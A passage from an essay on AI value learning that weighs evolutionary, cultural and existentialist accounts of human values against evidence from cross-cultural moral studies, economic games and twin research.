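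An obvious objection is that every known society has norms, which would be a strange coincidence if each had to teach its children to think in terms of them. Heyes can answer, as Locke did, that groups without norms would not have lasted. Every known society also uses fire, and we can explain that without an inborn fire-making mechanism. This reply is reasonable but hard to test, because every child psychologists can study has grown up among people who teach norms, and it would be unethical to raise a child without them.

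If Heyes is right, a learner that discarded everything cultural would lose far more than minor customs such as table manners. It might keep people's pleasure in company but discard their idea of fairness, and most people would not recognise what was left as their values.

### Genes and culture together

Gene-culture coevolution is a middle position that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists among the alternatives to evolutionary psychology. Its best-known proponents are Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who set it out in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. They treat genes and culture as two systems of inheritance, each changing the conditions under which the other evolves. For example, genes that allow adults to digest milk became common in populations that already kept cattle for milk.

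In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich uses the preparation of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, to explain why people copy one another so much. Women in the Colombian Amazon make it safe by scraping, grating and washing it and leaving it for days. Boiling is enough to remove the bitter taste, and poisoning from careless preparation takes years to appear, so a clever cook who skipped steps that seemed pointless would slowly have harmed her family. Selection in such conditions favours people who copy faithfully and choose carefully whom to copy. They may prefer whoever is successful or respected, or follow the majority.

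Boyd and Richerson's model of conformist learning shows what this can do to values. Let $p$ be the share of a community that holds some value, and let $D$, a number between 0 and 1, be the strength of people's tendency to favour the majority view beyond its actual share. After one round of learning, the share becomes

$$p' = p + D\,p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The last factor is positive if more than half the community holds the value and negative if less than half does, so majorities grow and minorities shrink. Suppose $D = 0.5$ in two villages, and 60% of people in one think widows should remarry, compared with 40% in the other. After one round the shares are 62.4% and 37.6%. After eight rounds they are about 91% and 9%, and eventually each village is unanimous. The villagers have identical evolved psychology, but they end up with opposite values because the shares who held the value at the start were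 slightly different.

The model is a simplification, since people also think for themselves and meet outsiders. But it shows that premise 1 could be true in a way that matters a lot for values and still leave premise 2 in doubt. An AI that learned only the evolved part would learn $D$, which gives no guidance about widows.

Dearnaley partly answers this in the comments on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*. If people who grow up in a society under threat consistently give social cohesion more weight relative to freedom, that tendency might itself be an adaptation, and he would then include the conditional rule in the definition of human values. This works well if danger has the same effect everywhere, but badly for the widows, where the rule would be "value whatever most people around you value". An AI following that rule would serve whatever values the village's history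 had produced, which is close to what the cultural view recommended.

### Sartre's denial of human nature

Existentialists object to the assumption, shared by evolutionary and cultural theorists, that something other than a person's own choices settles her values. The classic statement of this objection is *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), the text of a public lecture by the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. Warburton, in *A student's guide to Jean-Paul Sartre's Existentialism and Humanism*, calls it probably the most widely read of Sartre's philosophical works.

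Sartre argues that there is no human nature because there is no God to have conceived of one. He contrasts people with a paper-knife, whose maker knew what it was for before making it, so its essence (its definition and purpose) came before its existence. Sartre thought that many philosophers pictured people in the same way, as copies of an idea in God's mind, and kept this picture after giving up God. He concludes that without a maker, "existence precedes essence" in people, which means that a person first exists and then defines herself by what she does.

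Sartre's argument fails against an evolved human nature. Natural selection gave people common traits that no one had conceived beforehand, so a shared nature doesn't require a maker. The idea Sartre attacks is closer to the Aristotelian one, which Machery also rejects. In that view, as *Human Nature* explains, a creature contains the blueprint of the mature form it ought to realise.

Sartre has a better argument, which doesn't depend on atheism. He grants that some people have nervous temperaments but denies that anyone has a cowardly one. A man becomes a coward by giving way, and "a temperament is not an action". The same applies to any trait a biologist might find. Someone who learns that he has an inborn fear of strangers still has to decide whether to indulge or resist it. If he had a complete description of his evolved drives, he would know what he has to deal with, but he would still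 have to choose how to act.

Sartre accepts that people share what he calls the human condition. Everyone has to exist in a world, work and die. These limits are the same for a slave and a feudal lord, though each responds in his own way. Because people share these limits, anyone can understand another person's aims as an attempt to overcome, deny or live with them.

According to SuperSummary's study guide, Pierre Naville objected in the discussion after the lecture that Sartre's "human condition" was the eighteenth century's human nature under another name. He had a point, since people die and have to eat because of the kind of animal they are. But the distinction still matters for value learning, because Sartre's human condition is a set of problems that everyone faces, and a learner has to learn how people want those problems solved. For example, people disagree about whether to spend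 their last years on treatment or on travel.

Sartre calls hiding from this freedom bad faith, or "self-deception" in the English translation of the lecture. A man does this when he blames his passions for what he did, or claims that his values were imposed on him. An AI that told its user what human nature required of her would be offering her the same kind of excuse. If she left a party early because the AI had classed her as an introvert, she would be treating her own choice as a fact about herself.

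### The student who could not decide

During the German occupation of France, one of Sartre's students came to him for advice. The student's older brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French forces in England. His father was inclined to collaborate with the Germans and had quarrelled with his mother, who now lived only for her remaining son. He would certainly help her by staying, but if he left, he might get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office.

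Suppose that a value learner had complete data on this young man up to the moment of his decision, including everything he had done, said and felt. It could establish a good deal. It would find that he loved his mother and wanted revenge, and it might trace both to evolved drives. It could also estimate his chances of reaching England. Give his mother's need a weight of $w$ and the fight a weight of $1 - w$, and let $q$ be the chance that his leaving does the war effort any good. If full success is worth 1 on either side, staying is better when

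$$w > (1-w)\,q$$

With $q = 0.3$, he should stay if $w$ is above about 0.23. The learner can work out everything here except $w$, which is what the student was asking about.

The student had hoped to find it by consulting his feelings. If he loved his mother enough to give up everything else, he would stay. Sartre replied that "feeling is formed by the deeds that one does". The student could show that he loved her enough to stay only by staying, so he couldn't use the strength of his love to decide. On this account, $w$ is missing from the data because it doesn't exist yet.

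That seems too strong. The student had presumably made smaller sacrifices for his mother before. Someone who had seen him give up a holiday to nurse her, and then a job in another city, would have some evidence about $w$. Sartre would answer that past deeds don't bind anyone, since a coward can always stop being a coward. That is true, but most people don't change so abruptly, and the learner might correctly predict, with 80% confidence, that the student would stay.

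The prediction would be useful to an AI that had to prepare for either outcome, but of little use to the student. He asked what he should do, and people often do predictable things that they regret. The learner might try to improve on the prediction by working out what the student would think after living with each decision, but it could easily get two answers. If he stays, years of looking after his mother may convince him that nothing matters more than the people who depend on him, while if he goes, he may come to think that he could never have respected himself at home. Each later self would approve of his own choice, so more information about the future would not settle what he should do.

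Asking for advice doesn't avoid the problem either. Sartre points out that someone who consults a priest must first pick one, and that a priest in the Resistance will give different advice from a priest who collaborates. The student knew roughly what Sartre would tell him, which was "You are free, therefore choose". If he had instead consulted an AI built to follow evolved human nature, he would have made part of his decision by choosing it.

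Sartre's case is a problem for anyone who expects evolved values to rank every pair of outcomes. It is less of a problem for the claim that such values exist, because Sartre chose a dilemma in which nearly everyone can see reasons for both options. The student never considered leaving his mother to starve for no reason, and a learner could have ruled that out before the student decided.

### Why choices follow patterns

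If people create their values by free choice, it is surprising how alike those choices are. Most parents look after their children, and few people choose a life without friends. An existentialist can appeal to the shared human condition, since people who face the same problems will often arrive at the same solutions. But having a child doesn't by itself explain why most parents look after it, since they could ignore it. The explanation also has to include that they care about their children, and the obvious reason they care is evolutionary.

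The best existentialist reply is to accept this. Evolved drives can be part of the situation in which a person chooses, and can make her choices predictable, without determining them. A hungry woman will probably eat, but she may be on hunger strike. This reply is consistent, but it gives up the argument that human nature doesn't exist. It keeps only the claim that having an evolved desire never by itself settles whether to act on it, which bears on premise 5 but not on premise 1.

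Defenders of the evolutionary account can accept that people revise their values. Dearnaley suggests that reflecting on our values, and being willing to change them, is itself an evolved capacity and one that people value. An AI aiming at evolved values would then have a reason to let people revise what they want. Sartre reaches a similar conclusion from existentialist premises. He holds that a person who sees that values depend on her choices will want freedom for herself, and therefore for everyone else, so an existentialist target would have some content that applies to everybody.

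The table compares what each view would mean for a value learner. The evolutionary row follows *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, in which shared moral intuitions give only an approximate partial ordering, a ranking that covers some pairs of outcomes but not others.

| View | What the target is | What would change it | What evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | The preferences that most people share through evolution, including any shared rules by which upbringing shapes what they want | Genetic change across the population; a change in upbringing alters what the shared rules produce, but not the rules | Comparisons of unrelated societies, studies of twins and young children, and tests of what people learn most easily |
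| Blank-slate | The values that a particular community has taught its members, built on a few inborn drives | New teaching, laws, media or neighbours, and the AI itself if people learn from it | What the community praises, punishes and teaches its children, with regular updates |
| Existentialist | The commitments that each person makes by acting, together with everyone's freedom to make and revise them | The person's next decision | What she has done and what she now says she is committed to; for a new dilemma, her decision when she makes it |

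## Evidence on how far people share values

Premise 2 is that the traits people share through evolution include enough shared values to guide an AI. People can agree about values in three ways: they can recognise the same considerations, weigh them alike, or reach the same verdicts. A study that reports "universal values" may find only some of these kinds of agreement, and so fall well short of establishing the premise.

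Suppose Ana and Ben each run a firm, and each has a nephew who has applied for a job that a stranger would do better. Both think it is good to help relatives and good to treat applicants fairly, so they recognise the same considerations. Let $b$ be the benefit to the nephew, $u$ the unfairness to the stranger, and $w$ the weight an employer gives to family. The employer hires the nephew if

$$w\,b > (1-w)\,u$$

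Suppose $b = 5$ and $u = 6$. Ana, with $w = 0.6$, compares 3 with 2.4 and hires her nephew. Ben, with $w = 0.5$, compares 2.5 with 3 and hires the stranger. If the stranger is so much better that $u = 10$, both hire the stranger. People with different weights can agree in easy cases like this, but an AI that had learned only that family and fairness both matter would not have enough information to advise either of them when $u = 6$.

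### Seven kinds of cooperation

The best evidence that people recognise the same considerations comes from anthropology. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the problems of living together. The theory predicts that every society will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

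They selected 60 societies from around the world from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of anthropologists' descriptions of hundreds of societies. From 603 sources they collected 3,460 paragraphs that seemed to concern morality. Coders then marked whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. This produced 962 observations, and in 961 of them the behaviour was presented as good. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific people who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid. Seven other paragraphs showed the Chuuk approving of respect for property.

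The study found no society that condemns any of the seven, which is impressive, but its coders needed little evidence to record approval. A paragraph that merely mentioned "property rights" was enough. Two of the three coders had written the study, and the third did not know its hypothesis. Before they discussed their differences, agreement between the third coder and the other two was only moderate overall, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For fairness, it was 0.14. The third coder had counted ordinary sharing as fairness, whereas the other two wanted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute.

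The coders found approval of property in 90% of the 60 societies but approval of fairness in 15%, or nine societies. The other 51 may still have valued fairness, because the ethnographers weren't writing to test the theory, and societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the seven values. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, lists missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes among the biases of research on coded ethnographies.

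Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) later extended the search to 256 societies in *Moral universals* by having a computer count words in 9,653 paragraphs. They compiled a list of words for each of the seven values, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism. To check the method, they compared its results with the earlier hand coding. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method detected each value.

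| Value | Original 60, coded by hand | Original 60, predicted from word counts | 196 other societies, predicted from word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (word counts include generosity) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

Word counts are a poor substitute for reading. Human coders had found family values in 138 of the paragraphs used for the comparison. The program flagged 579, only 110 of which were among those 138. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably errs about equally across societies, so the other 196 societies are probably much like the original 60. That is plausible, but weaker evidence than a second study by hand. A word count also doesn't distinguish approval from disapproval. One ethnographer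 wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. A paragraph like that contains words for bravery even though the people it describes don't admire it.

The list of seven is probably incomplete too. *Culture and morality*, a 2025 editorial on cultural psychology, describes a "divinity code" concerned with sacred order and the purity of body and soul. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises the cooperation theory for neglecting disgust. So even if people share all seven considerations, some may also care deeply about considerations that their neighbours hardly recognise.

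### What a shared list leaves open

Curry and colleagues concluded that "Hume was right, and Locke was wrong". David Hume held that all nations esteem certain qualities, such as courage and fidelity, while Locke thought that some society somewhere condemned almost every moral principle. The study is good evidence against Locke's general claim, but it does not resolve his best example, the Roman practice of leaving unwanted babies to die. The study's coders would have recorded the Romans as approving of care for one's family despite this practice.

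The same problem arises with property. Almost every society in the sample respected it, but societies differed over who could own what, including whether people could own one another. A slave and a slave-owner might agree that stealing is wrong. A value learner that recorded only their agreement would have missed what mattered most to the slave, which was whether a person can be owned at all.

The study did not measure how strongly people held the seven values or how they settled conflicts between those values. The researchers' impression was that societies ranked the values differently. Some societies seemed to put family before the group while others did the reverse, and an obligation to take revenge sometimes, but not always, outweighed the wish for peace within the group. A summary published by the online magazine TVOL (2018) claimed that everyone agrees that promoting the common good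 is right. The study cannot support a claim about everyone, because an ethnography describes a society's norms and may not mention the people who reject them.

Some evidence suggests that people agree on how much weight to give different values. In a supplement, Curry and colleagues describe an older survey of attitudes to antisocial acts in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia. People in the six countries broadly agreed on how to rank the offences and how much official punishment they deserved. But ranking bad acts is easier than deciding how much loyalty to sacrifice for fairness.

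### Dividing money in 15 societies

Economic games measure weights more directly, because people must give up money to act on their values. In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives one player a sum of money, and that player offers part of it to a second player. If the second player accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the second would accept any offer above zero, so the first would offer as little as possible.

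University students playing the ultimatum game offer 40–45% of the money on average and refuse offers of 20% about half the time. To find out whether this was typical of humans, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, ran the game with 564 pairs of people in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The players were anonymous to one another, played once, and usually divided at least a day's wages.

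Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money, among the Machiguenga of Peru, to 58% in Lamalera, a whale-hunting community in Indonesia. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, although almost half were for 30% or less, while the Hadza of Tanzania refused 43% of offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half nearly as often as low ones. In both societies, accepting a large gift creates a debt that the giver may call in at an inconvenient time, so a generous offer can be unwelcome.

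Henrich and colleagues found no society in which people behaved as if they cared only about their own money, which suggests that some concern for how others fare, or for what they think, is very widespread. However, a high offer in the ultimatum game may reflect fear of refusal rather than generosity. The dictator game removes that motive because the second player can't refuse. In the three societies where the researchers ran it, people still gave money away, but the average gift varied from 20% among the Hadza to 31% among the Orma of Kenya and 32% among the Tsimane.

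The differences between societies were not random. Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much their economies depended on cooperation beyond the immediate family ($C$), and by an index of market integration ($M$) that also took in the size of settlements and the complexity of politics. They made most of these rankings in an unusual way. The researchers stood in a line, compared the society each had studied with those of their neighbours, and swapped places until nobody needed to move. The equation that best predicted a society's average offer, as a share of the money, was

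$$\text{offer} = 0.261 + 0.021\,C + 0.012\,M$$

For the Machiguenga, with $C = 1$ and $M = 4.5$, the model predicts an offer of 34%, compared with an actual 26%. For Lamalera, with $C = 7$ and $M = 9$, it predicts 52%, compared with 58%. The two rankings account for 47% of the variation between societies. The rankings are subjective, and the study can't show whether markets make people more generous or generous people build markets more easily.

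Living conditions do not fully explain why groups differ in how much they share. The Achuar and Quichua of one Ecuadorian community live side by side and often intermarry. Researchers paired players from the two groups at random in an ultimatum game, so both groups faced the same chance of refusal. Achuar players offered 43% of the stake on average, and Quichua players offered 25%. Different customs are the obvious explanation for the gap.

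Group membership, however, accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, so most of the variation was between people in the same group. Some of that is probably noise, since each person made only one offer. Age, sex, wealth and schooling did not consistently predict who would offer more. An AI that knew only which society someone came from would often be wrong about how that person would divide the money.

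### Students and volunteers

Researchers had missed much of this variety because they mostly studied students. Earlier ultimatum experiments in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta had found little difference between cities. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychology in general had the same problem. They called the usual participants WEIRD because they came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. One survey they cited found that 96% of the participants in studies published in leading psychology journals came from countries with 12% of the world's population.

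Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan reviewed cross-cultural studies and found that WEIRD people were often at one extreme. Even simple visual judgements varied. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American students saw a large difference, whereas San foragers in the Kalahari saw almost none. The review does not show that values vary as much as this, but a preference found only in WEIRD samples is poor evidence for premise 2. Much of the text that language models learn from is similarly biased towards WEIRD people.

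For the Moral Machine experiment, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) built a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied. For example, the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries. The participants were volunteers with internet access, and many were young, educated men, so they did not represent their countries well.

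A preference that everybody shares can still lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose that a car must hit either one child or two old people. Count each life as 1, and add a bonus $y$ for youth. Then a person spares the child if

$$1 + y > 2$$

Given a choice between one child and two old people, someone with $y = 1.2$ spares the child and someone with $y = 0.5$ spares the two old people. Both would spare a child over one old person, and two old people over one, so they would agree completely in a survey limited to those easier questions.

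Awad and colleagues (2020) put three versions of the trolley problem to 70,000 people in 42 countries. In each version, a person can save five people by doing something that kills one. In every country, more people approved of diverting a trolley towards one man than of pushing a man in front of it, but the share who approved of each act varied between countries.

People sometimes disagree because they share a way of judging. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) found that people tended to judge a wrong less harshly if it had happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority approved of it. Two villages that share this tendency may disagree about the same theft, because the village where it happened judges it more harshly.

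These studies give a value learner good reason to assume that people nearly everywhere care about family, group, reciprocity and property, though the evidence for fairness is thinner. They give no reason to assume that people weigh these things alike, and the games are strong evidence against it. A value learner can expect people's judgments to agree widely when one option is much better on the considerations they share, and much less when those considerations conflict. This agreement is enough to rule out some terrible plans, but not to decide how a town should divide its budget.

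### Where the agreement comes from

Premise 2 also requires the shared values to result from evolution. A value could be universal because selection built it into people, because every society faces the same problems, or because societies learned it from one another. Anthropologists call the last possibility Galton's problem. If ten neighbouring peoples took a rule from one ancestral culture, they provide one independent piece of evidence, not ten. Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that the sample does not eliminate it.

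Their results also can't distinguish between the other two explanations, because their theory allows both biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. In a published comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that they make no specific claims about what is innate and what people learn. The data fit Locke's example of promise-keeping robbers as well as they fit an inborn sense of reciprocity.

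Studies of babies could help, since babies have had little time to learn. Bloom says that even the youngest babies psychologists can test disapprove of hitting. But hitting isn't on the list of seven, and Curry and colleagues deny that it is a basic moral wrong, because people approve of harm in self-defence or as punishment. The research on babies is also less secure than it once seemed. In a well-known 2007 study that Bloom co-wrote, babies watched one wooden shape help another up a hill and a third push it down, and most then reached for the helper. When Kelsey Lucca and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in dozens of laboratories, babies chose the helper only about half the time.

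The evidence about differences is clearer. The Achuar and Quichua are unlikely to differ in their evolved psychology in a way that would explain such different offers. Even if both groups share an evolved tendency to follow the majority, as in Boyd and Richerson's model, a learner would still have to find out each group's custom.

### What twin studies measure

Twin studies may seem to be a way of detecting evolved values. Curry and colleagues themselves predict that if people have inborn machinery for each kind of cooperation, the corresponding moral values will be moderately heritable. Heritability, however, is a measure of why people differ. It is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. With $V_G$ for the genetic variance and $V_E$ for the variance due to everything else, and assuming that the two are independent,

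$$h^2 = \frac{V_G}{V_G + V_E}$$

In a hypothetical town, people rate how strongly they hold two preferences from 0 to 100. For wanting their children to live, everyone has the same relevant genes and scores 95, give or take 2 points depending on how well they slept. For enjoying crowds, the starting point is 50. Half the people carry a version of a gene that adds 20 points, and the other half carry one that subtracts 20. Upbringing independently adds or subtracts 10.

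| Preference | Scores in the town | $V_G$ | $V_E$ | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting one's children to live | 93 or 97 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Enjoying crowds | 20, 40, 60 or 80 | 400 | 100 | 0.8 |

Suppose everyone in a town wants their children to live, but only some people enjoy crowds. Wanting one's children to live could be entirely a product of evolution, but its heritability is zero because no genetic differences affect it, while enjoying crowds is highly heritable. A learner that looked for shared values by picking heritable ones would choose the wrong preference. Low heritability isn't a sign of an evolved value either, since a custom that everyone had learned would also have zero heritability. If everyone in the town had the same upbringing, the heritability of enjoying crowds would rise to 1 without any change in their genes.

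Researchers can't usually observe $V_G$ directly, so they compare two kinds of twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. As *The genetic basis of music ability* explains, if identical twins are much more alike in some trait, that suggests a genetic influence. If $r_I$ and $r_F$ are the correlations for identical and fraternal twins, a simple estimate divides the variation into genes ($A$), the environment that twins share ($C$) and everything else ($E$):

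$$A = 2(r_I - r_F), \qquad C = 2r_F - r_I, \qquad E = 1 - r_I$$

*Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* reports how closely twins resemble each other in cooperativeness, a personality trait that includes tolerance and helpfulness. The correlation was 0.59 for 423 pairs of identical twins and 0.40 for 408 pairs of fraternal twins. The formulas give $A = 0.38$ (genes), $C = 0.21$ (family environment) and $E = 0.41$ (unshared environment and measurement error), which match the study's own estimates. The estimate for genes is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.57. The share for family environment may be lower later in life. *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, a twin study of people's concern to leave a legacy, notes that shared environment usually has only a modest influence on adult traits.

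The method assumes that the environments of identical twins are no more alike than those of fraternal twins. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more similarly, and this makes them more similar in the trait, the formulas overestimate the influence of genes.

A Swedish figure may also not hold worldwide. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023) make this point about happiness in *Worldwide Well-Being*, because most twin studies measure differences within one country and ignore differences between national averages. Suppose a trait has a genetic variance of 40 and an environmental variance of 60 within every country, so its heritability is 0.4. If environmental differences between countries add a variance of 100, the worldwide heritability is 40/200, or 0.2.

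Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) report in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* that earlier twin studies had found some genetic influences common to personality and values. They compared a score combining many genetic variants linked to neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress, with people's answers to a questionnaire about their values. The questionnaire is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The link between the genetic score and the importance people gave to each value rose and fell in a regular wave around the circle. This bears on premise 2 because, if genes affect people's priorities in this way, people would weigh values somewhat differently even if they all had the same upbringing.

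### Whether the evolutionary hypotheses are testable

Critics often say that evolutionary explanations of behaviour are just stories. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that when one story about a trait's usefulness failed, their colleagues made up another. Someone who notices that people like gossip, for example, can always think of a way it helped hunter-gatherers.

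Bloom raised a version of this worry about the cooperation theory, asking whether anarchists who reject deference to superiors, or utilitarians who deny that family has special moral weight, would count against it. Curry and colleagues replied that they had looked for societies with such views and found none, and that these people are probably outliers. Their study could have contradicted the theory, for example by finding twenty societies that despised bravery. But the theory can accommodate some apparent counterexamples, because it allows that people may condemn one form of cooperation when it interferes with a larger one. Curry and colleagues explained the Chuuk's admiration for theft this way, as respect for dominance overriding respect for property.

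Moral rules that have nothing to do with cooperation would also count against the theory. In another comment, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cite the ban on killing cows in India and the widespread objection to selling kidneys, which they think prevents exchanges that would benefit both sides. Bloom adds rules about sex. Curry and colleagues expect closer study to show that many sexual rules are about cooperation, but they grant that nobody has shown this yet.

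Evolutionary hypotheses are easiest to test when they predict something that nobody has looked for. Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides did this in *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007). People can't see each other's genes, so if selection favoured helping siblings and avoiding sex with them, people should have evolved some way of recognising their siblings. An older child can watch her mother care for a new baby. A younger child never saw his older sister as a newborn, so he has to rely on another cue, such as how long they have lived together. The researchers therefore predicted that years of living together would matter for the younger child but not for the older one, a difference that a general claim about the importance of family would not predict. They found this pattern both in how much people helped their siblings and in how disgusting they found the thought of incest with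 them.

In 1999 Ian Penton-Voak and colleagues reported that women preferred more masculine faces at the most fertile point of their menstrual cycle. The proposed explanation was that masculine features indicated good genes, which mattered most when a woman could conceive. But when Benedict Jones and colleagues (2018) tested 584 women repeatedly and measured hormones in their saliva, they found no compelling evidence that the preference changed with the women's hormone levels.

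Some of these hypotheses can be tested, though others are too vague. The cooperation theory also predicts that societies will give more weight to whichever kinds of cooperation are most useful to them, which bears directly on premise 2. The ultimatum games fit this prediction well, since offers were higher where livelihoods depended on people outside the family. But the theory that people simply learn whatever customs work locally predicts the same thing. To tell the two theories apart, researchers would need cases where the evolved response and the useful custom differ.

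## What exactly an AI would be told to learn

Even if people nearly everywhere share some values because of how humans evolved, "evolved human values" could mean several things. A designer who wants an AI to learn those values has to choose one meaning, and the AI would behave very differently depending on her choice. According to Premise 3, she can also state the target in a form that ranks outcomes as better or worse, but whether she can do so depends on which meaning she chooses.

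### Four possible targets

Nadia has a sweet tooth and asks a household AI to plan her meals. Every Sunday she and her sister bake cinnamon buns. Their father has diabetes, and when Nadia thinks calmly, she wishes she ate less sugar. An AI trying to serve her evolved values might aim at any of four things.

| Target | What sugar has to do with it | What the AI would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive fitness | Sugar matters only if it affects how many descendants she and her relatives leave | The diet that most increases that number |
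| Evolved drives | Sweet things taste good to her | Anything sweet, including a calorie-free sweetener |
| Learned values | She loves the Sunday buns | The buns, with her sister there to bake them |
| Values endorsed on reflection | She wishes she ate less sugar | Fewer sweets, though perhaps still the buns |

The sweetener shows how much the first two targets can differ. It has the taste that Nadia's inborn drive responds to, but provides none of the energy that made the drive useful to her ancestors. It is also a poor substitute for the buns, because she values them partly for the company.

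Reflection can move people further from their evolved values than wanting to eat less sugar does. Dale and Saad discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, which are attempts to undermine moral beliefs by pointing to their evolutionary origin. They note that following these arguments would mean drastically changing human values. If such an argument convinced Nadia, she might give up a moral belief because she had learned that it evolved.

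### Why almost nobody proposes fitness

As Sotala explained, people did not evolve to aim at fitness. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, he argues that selection didn't even select for fitness.

His example is a breeder who likes pale moths. A gene for colour comes in a light and a dark version, and each moth carries two copies. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder picks the moths that look pale enough to him, which turn out to be all of the first group, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the original 120 light copies become 5,400, and the original 80 dark copies become 2,600. The fitness of each version is the number of new copies per old one:

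$$\frac{5400}{120} = 45, \qquad \frac{2600}{80} = 32.5$$

The breeder was selecting for pale moths. The two numbers measure how strongly his choices favoured the light version, so it would be odd to say he was breeding for fitness. The arithmetic stays the same if we replace him with birds that eat the most visible moths. Soot once made dark moths harder to see in some English cities, so selection there favoured dark colouring until the air became cleaner.

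Any trait that selection favours leaves more copies of its genes by definition, so a learner can't use this common feature to work out what people want. Sotala thinks people mostly still want what selection gave them reasons to want, including sex, having children and looking after them. A couple who use contraception are acting on their desire for sex and weighing their desire for children against other things. He adds that foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers, so limiting family size is not a modern departure from human nature.

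Biologists sometimes say that organisms carry out their adaptations and do not pursue fitness. An AI that pursued fitness on Nadia's behalf would have a reason to hide her contraceptives. That leaves the drives, the learned values and the endorsed values as serious candidates for what the AI should learn.

### What genes can specify

Turner (2022) argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes can't directly specify values such as honesty or care for one's family. If he is right, a designer couldn't simply read these values off the inborn part of human psychology.

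Turner compares the genome to an engineer who wants to build an AI that values trees. The AI will form a concept of a tree during training. Before training, the engineer can't know where in the network the concept will be or how the network will encode it, so she can't yet write a program that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are. Genes face a similar problem. Turner thinks people form their concepts in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and that its connections probably start out random. If so, genes can't build a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death, her family or cheating on her partner.

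Genes can connect a circuit to the senses, however, because the nerve cells of the eye are in predictable places. Turner is willing to assume that people have an inborn detector for cute faces that triggers a feeling of reward. Sugar fits his argument because the tongue is in a predictable place too. Genes can make sweetness pleasant, but Nadia has to learn to love a particular bun or to care about her health.

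Genes could specify where in the brain to find a concept if everyone's concepts ended up in roughly the same places. Turner objects that people born blind develop very different functional areas in their brains. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people have the concept of a person would be wired to the wrong place in someone born blind. If people cared about one another because of such a circuit, people born blind should lack that concern.

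Turner at first gave only a 4% chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events, raised it to 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%. An objection from one of the post's reviewers makes that seem too low. The reviewer pointed out that evolution built circuits for controlling behaviour before it built the cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body that those older circuits influence. Merely thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon can set off the old fear response. Genes may therefore affect what people feel about a learned concept without having access to it. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked what evidence there was that the argument extends to abstract concepts.

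The psychologist Geoffrey Miller rejects shard theory, the broader theory Turner developed with Quintin Pope, in which people build their values from crude inborn rewards. In his comments, Miller says it greatly underestimates how many motivations evolved and how well adapted they are.

If Turner is even roughly right, the drives are much easier to state than the learned values. A commenter on Miller's *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing the inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of informal computer code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions, because people have about 25,000 genes but something like 100 trillion connections between brain cells. A designer might therefore hope to write down the evolved drives one day, but few people would recognise the result as a description of their values.

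### How inborn drives could steer learning

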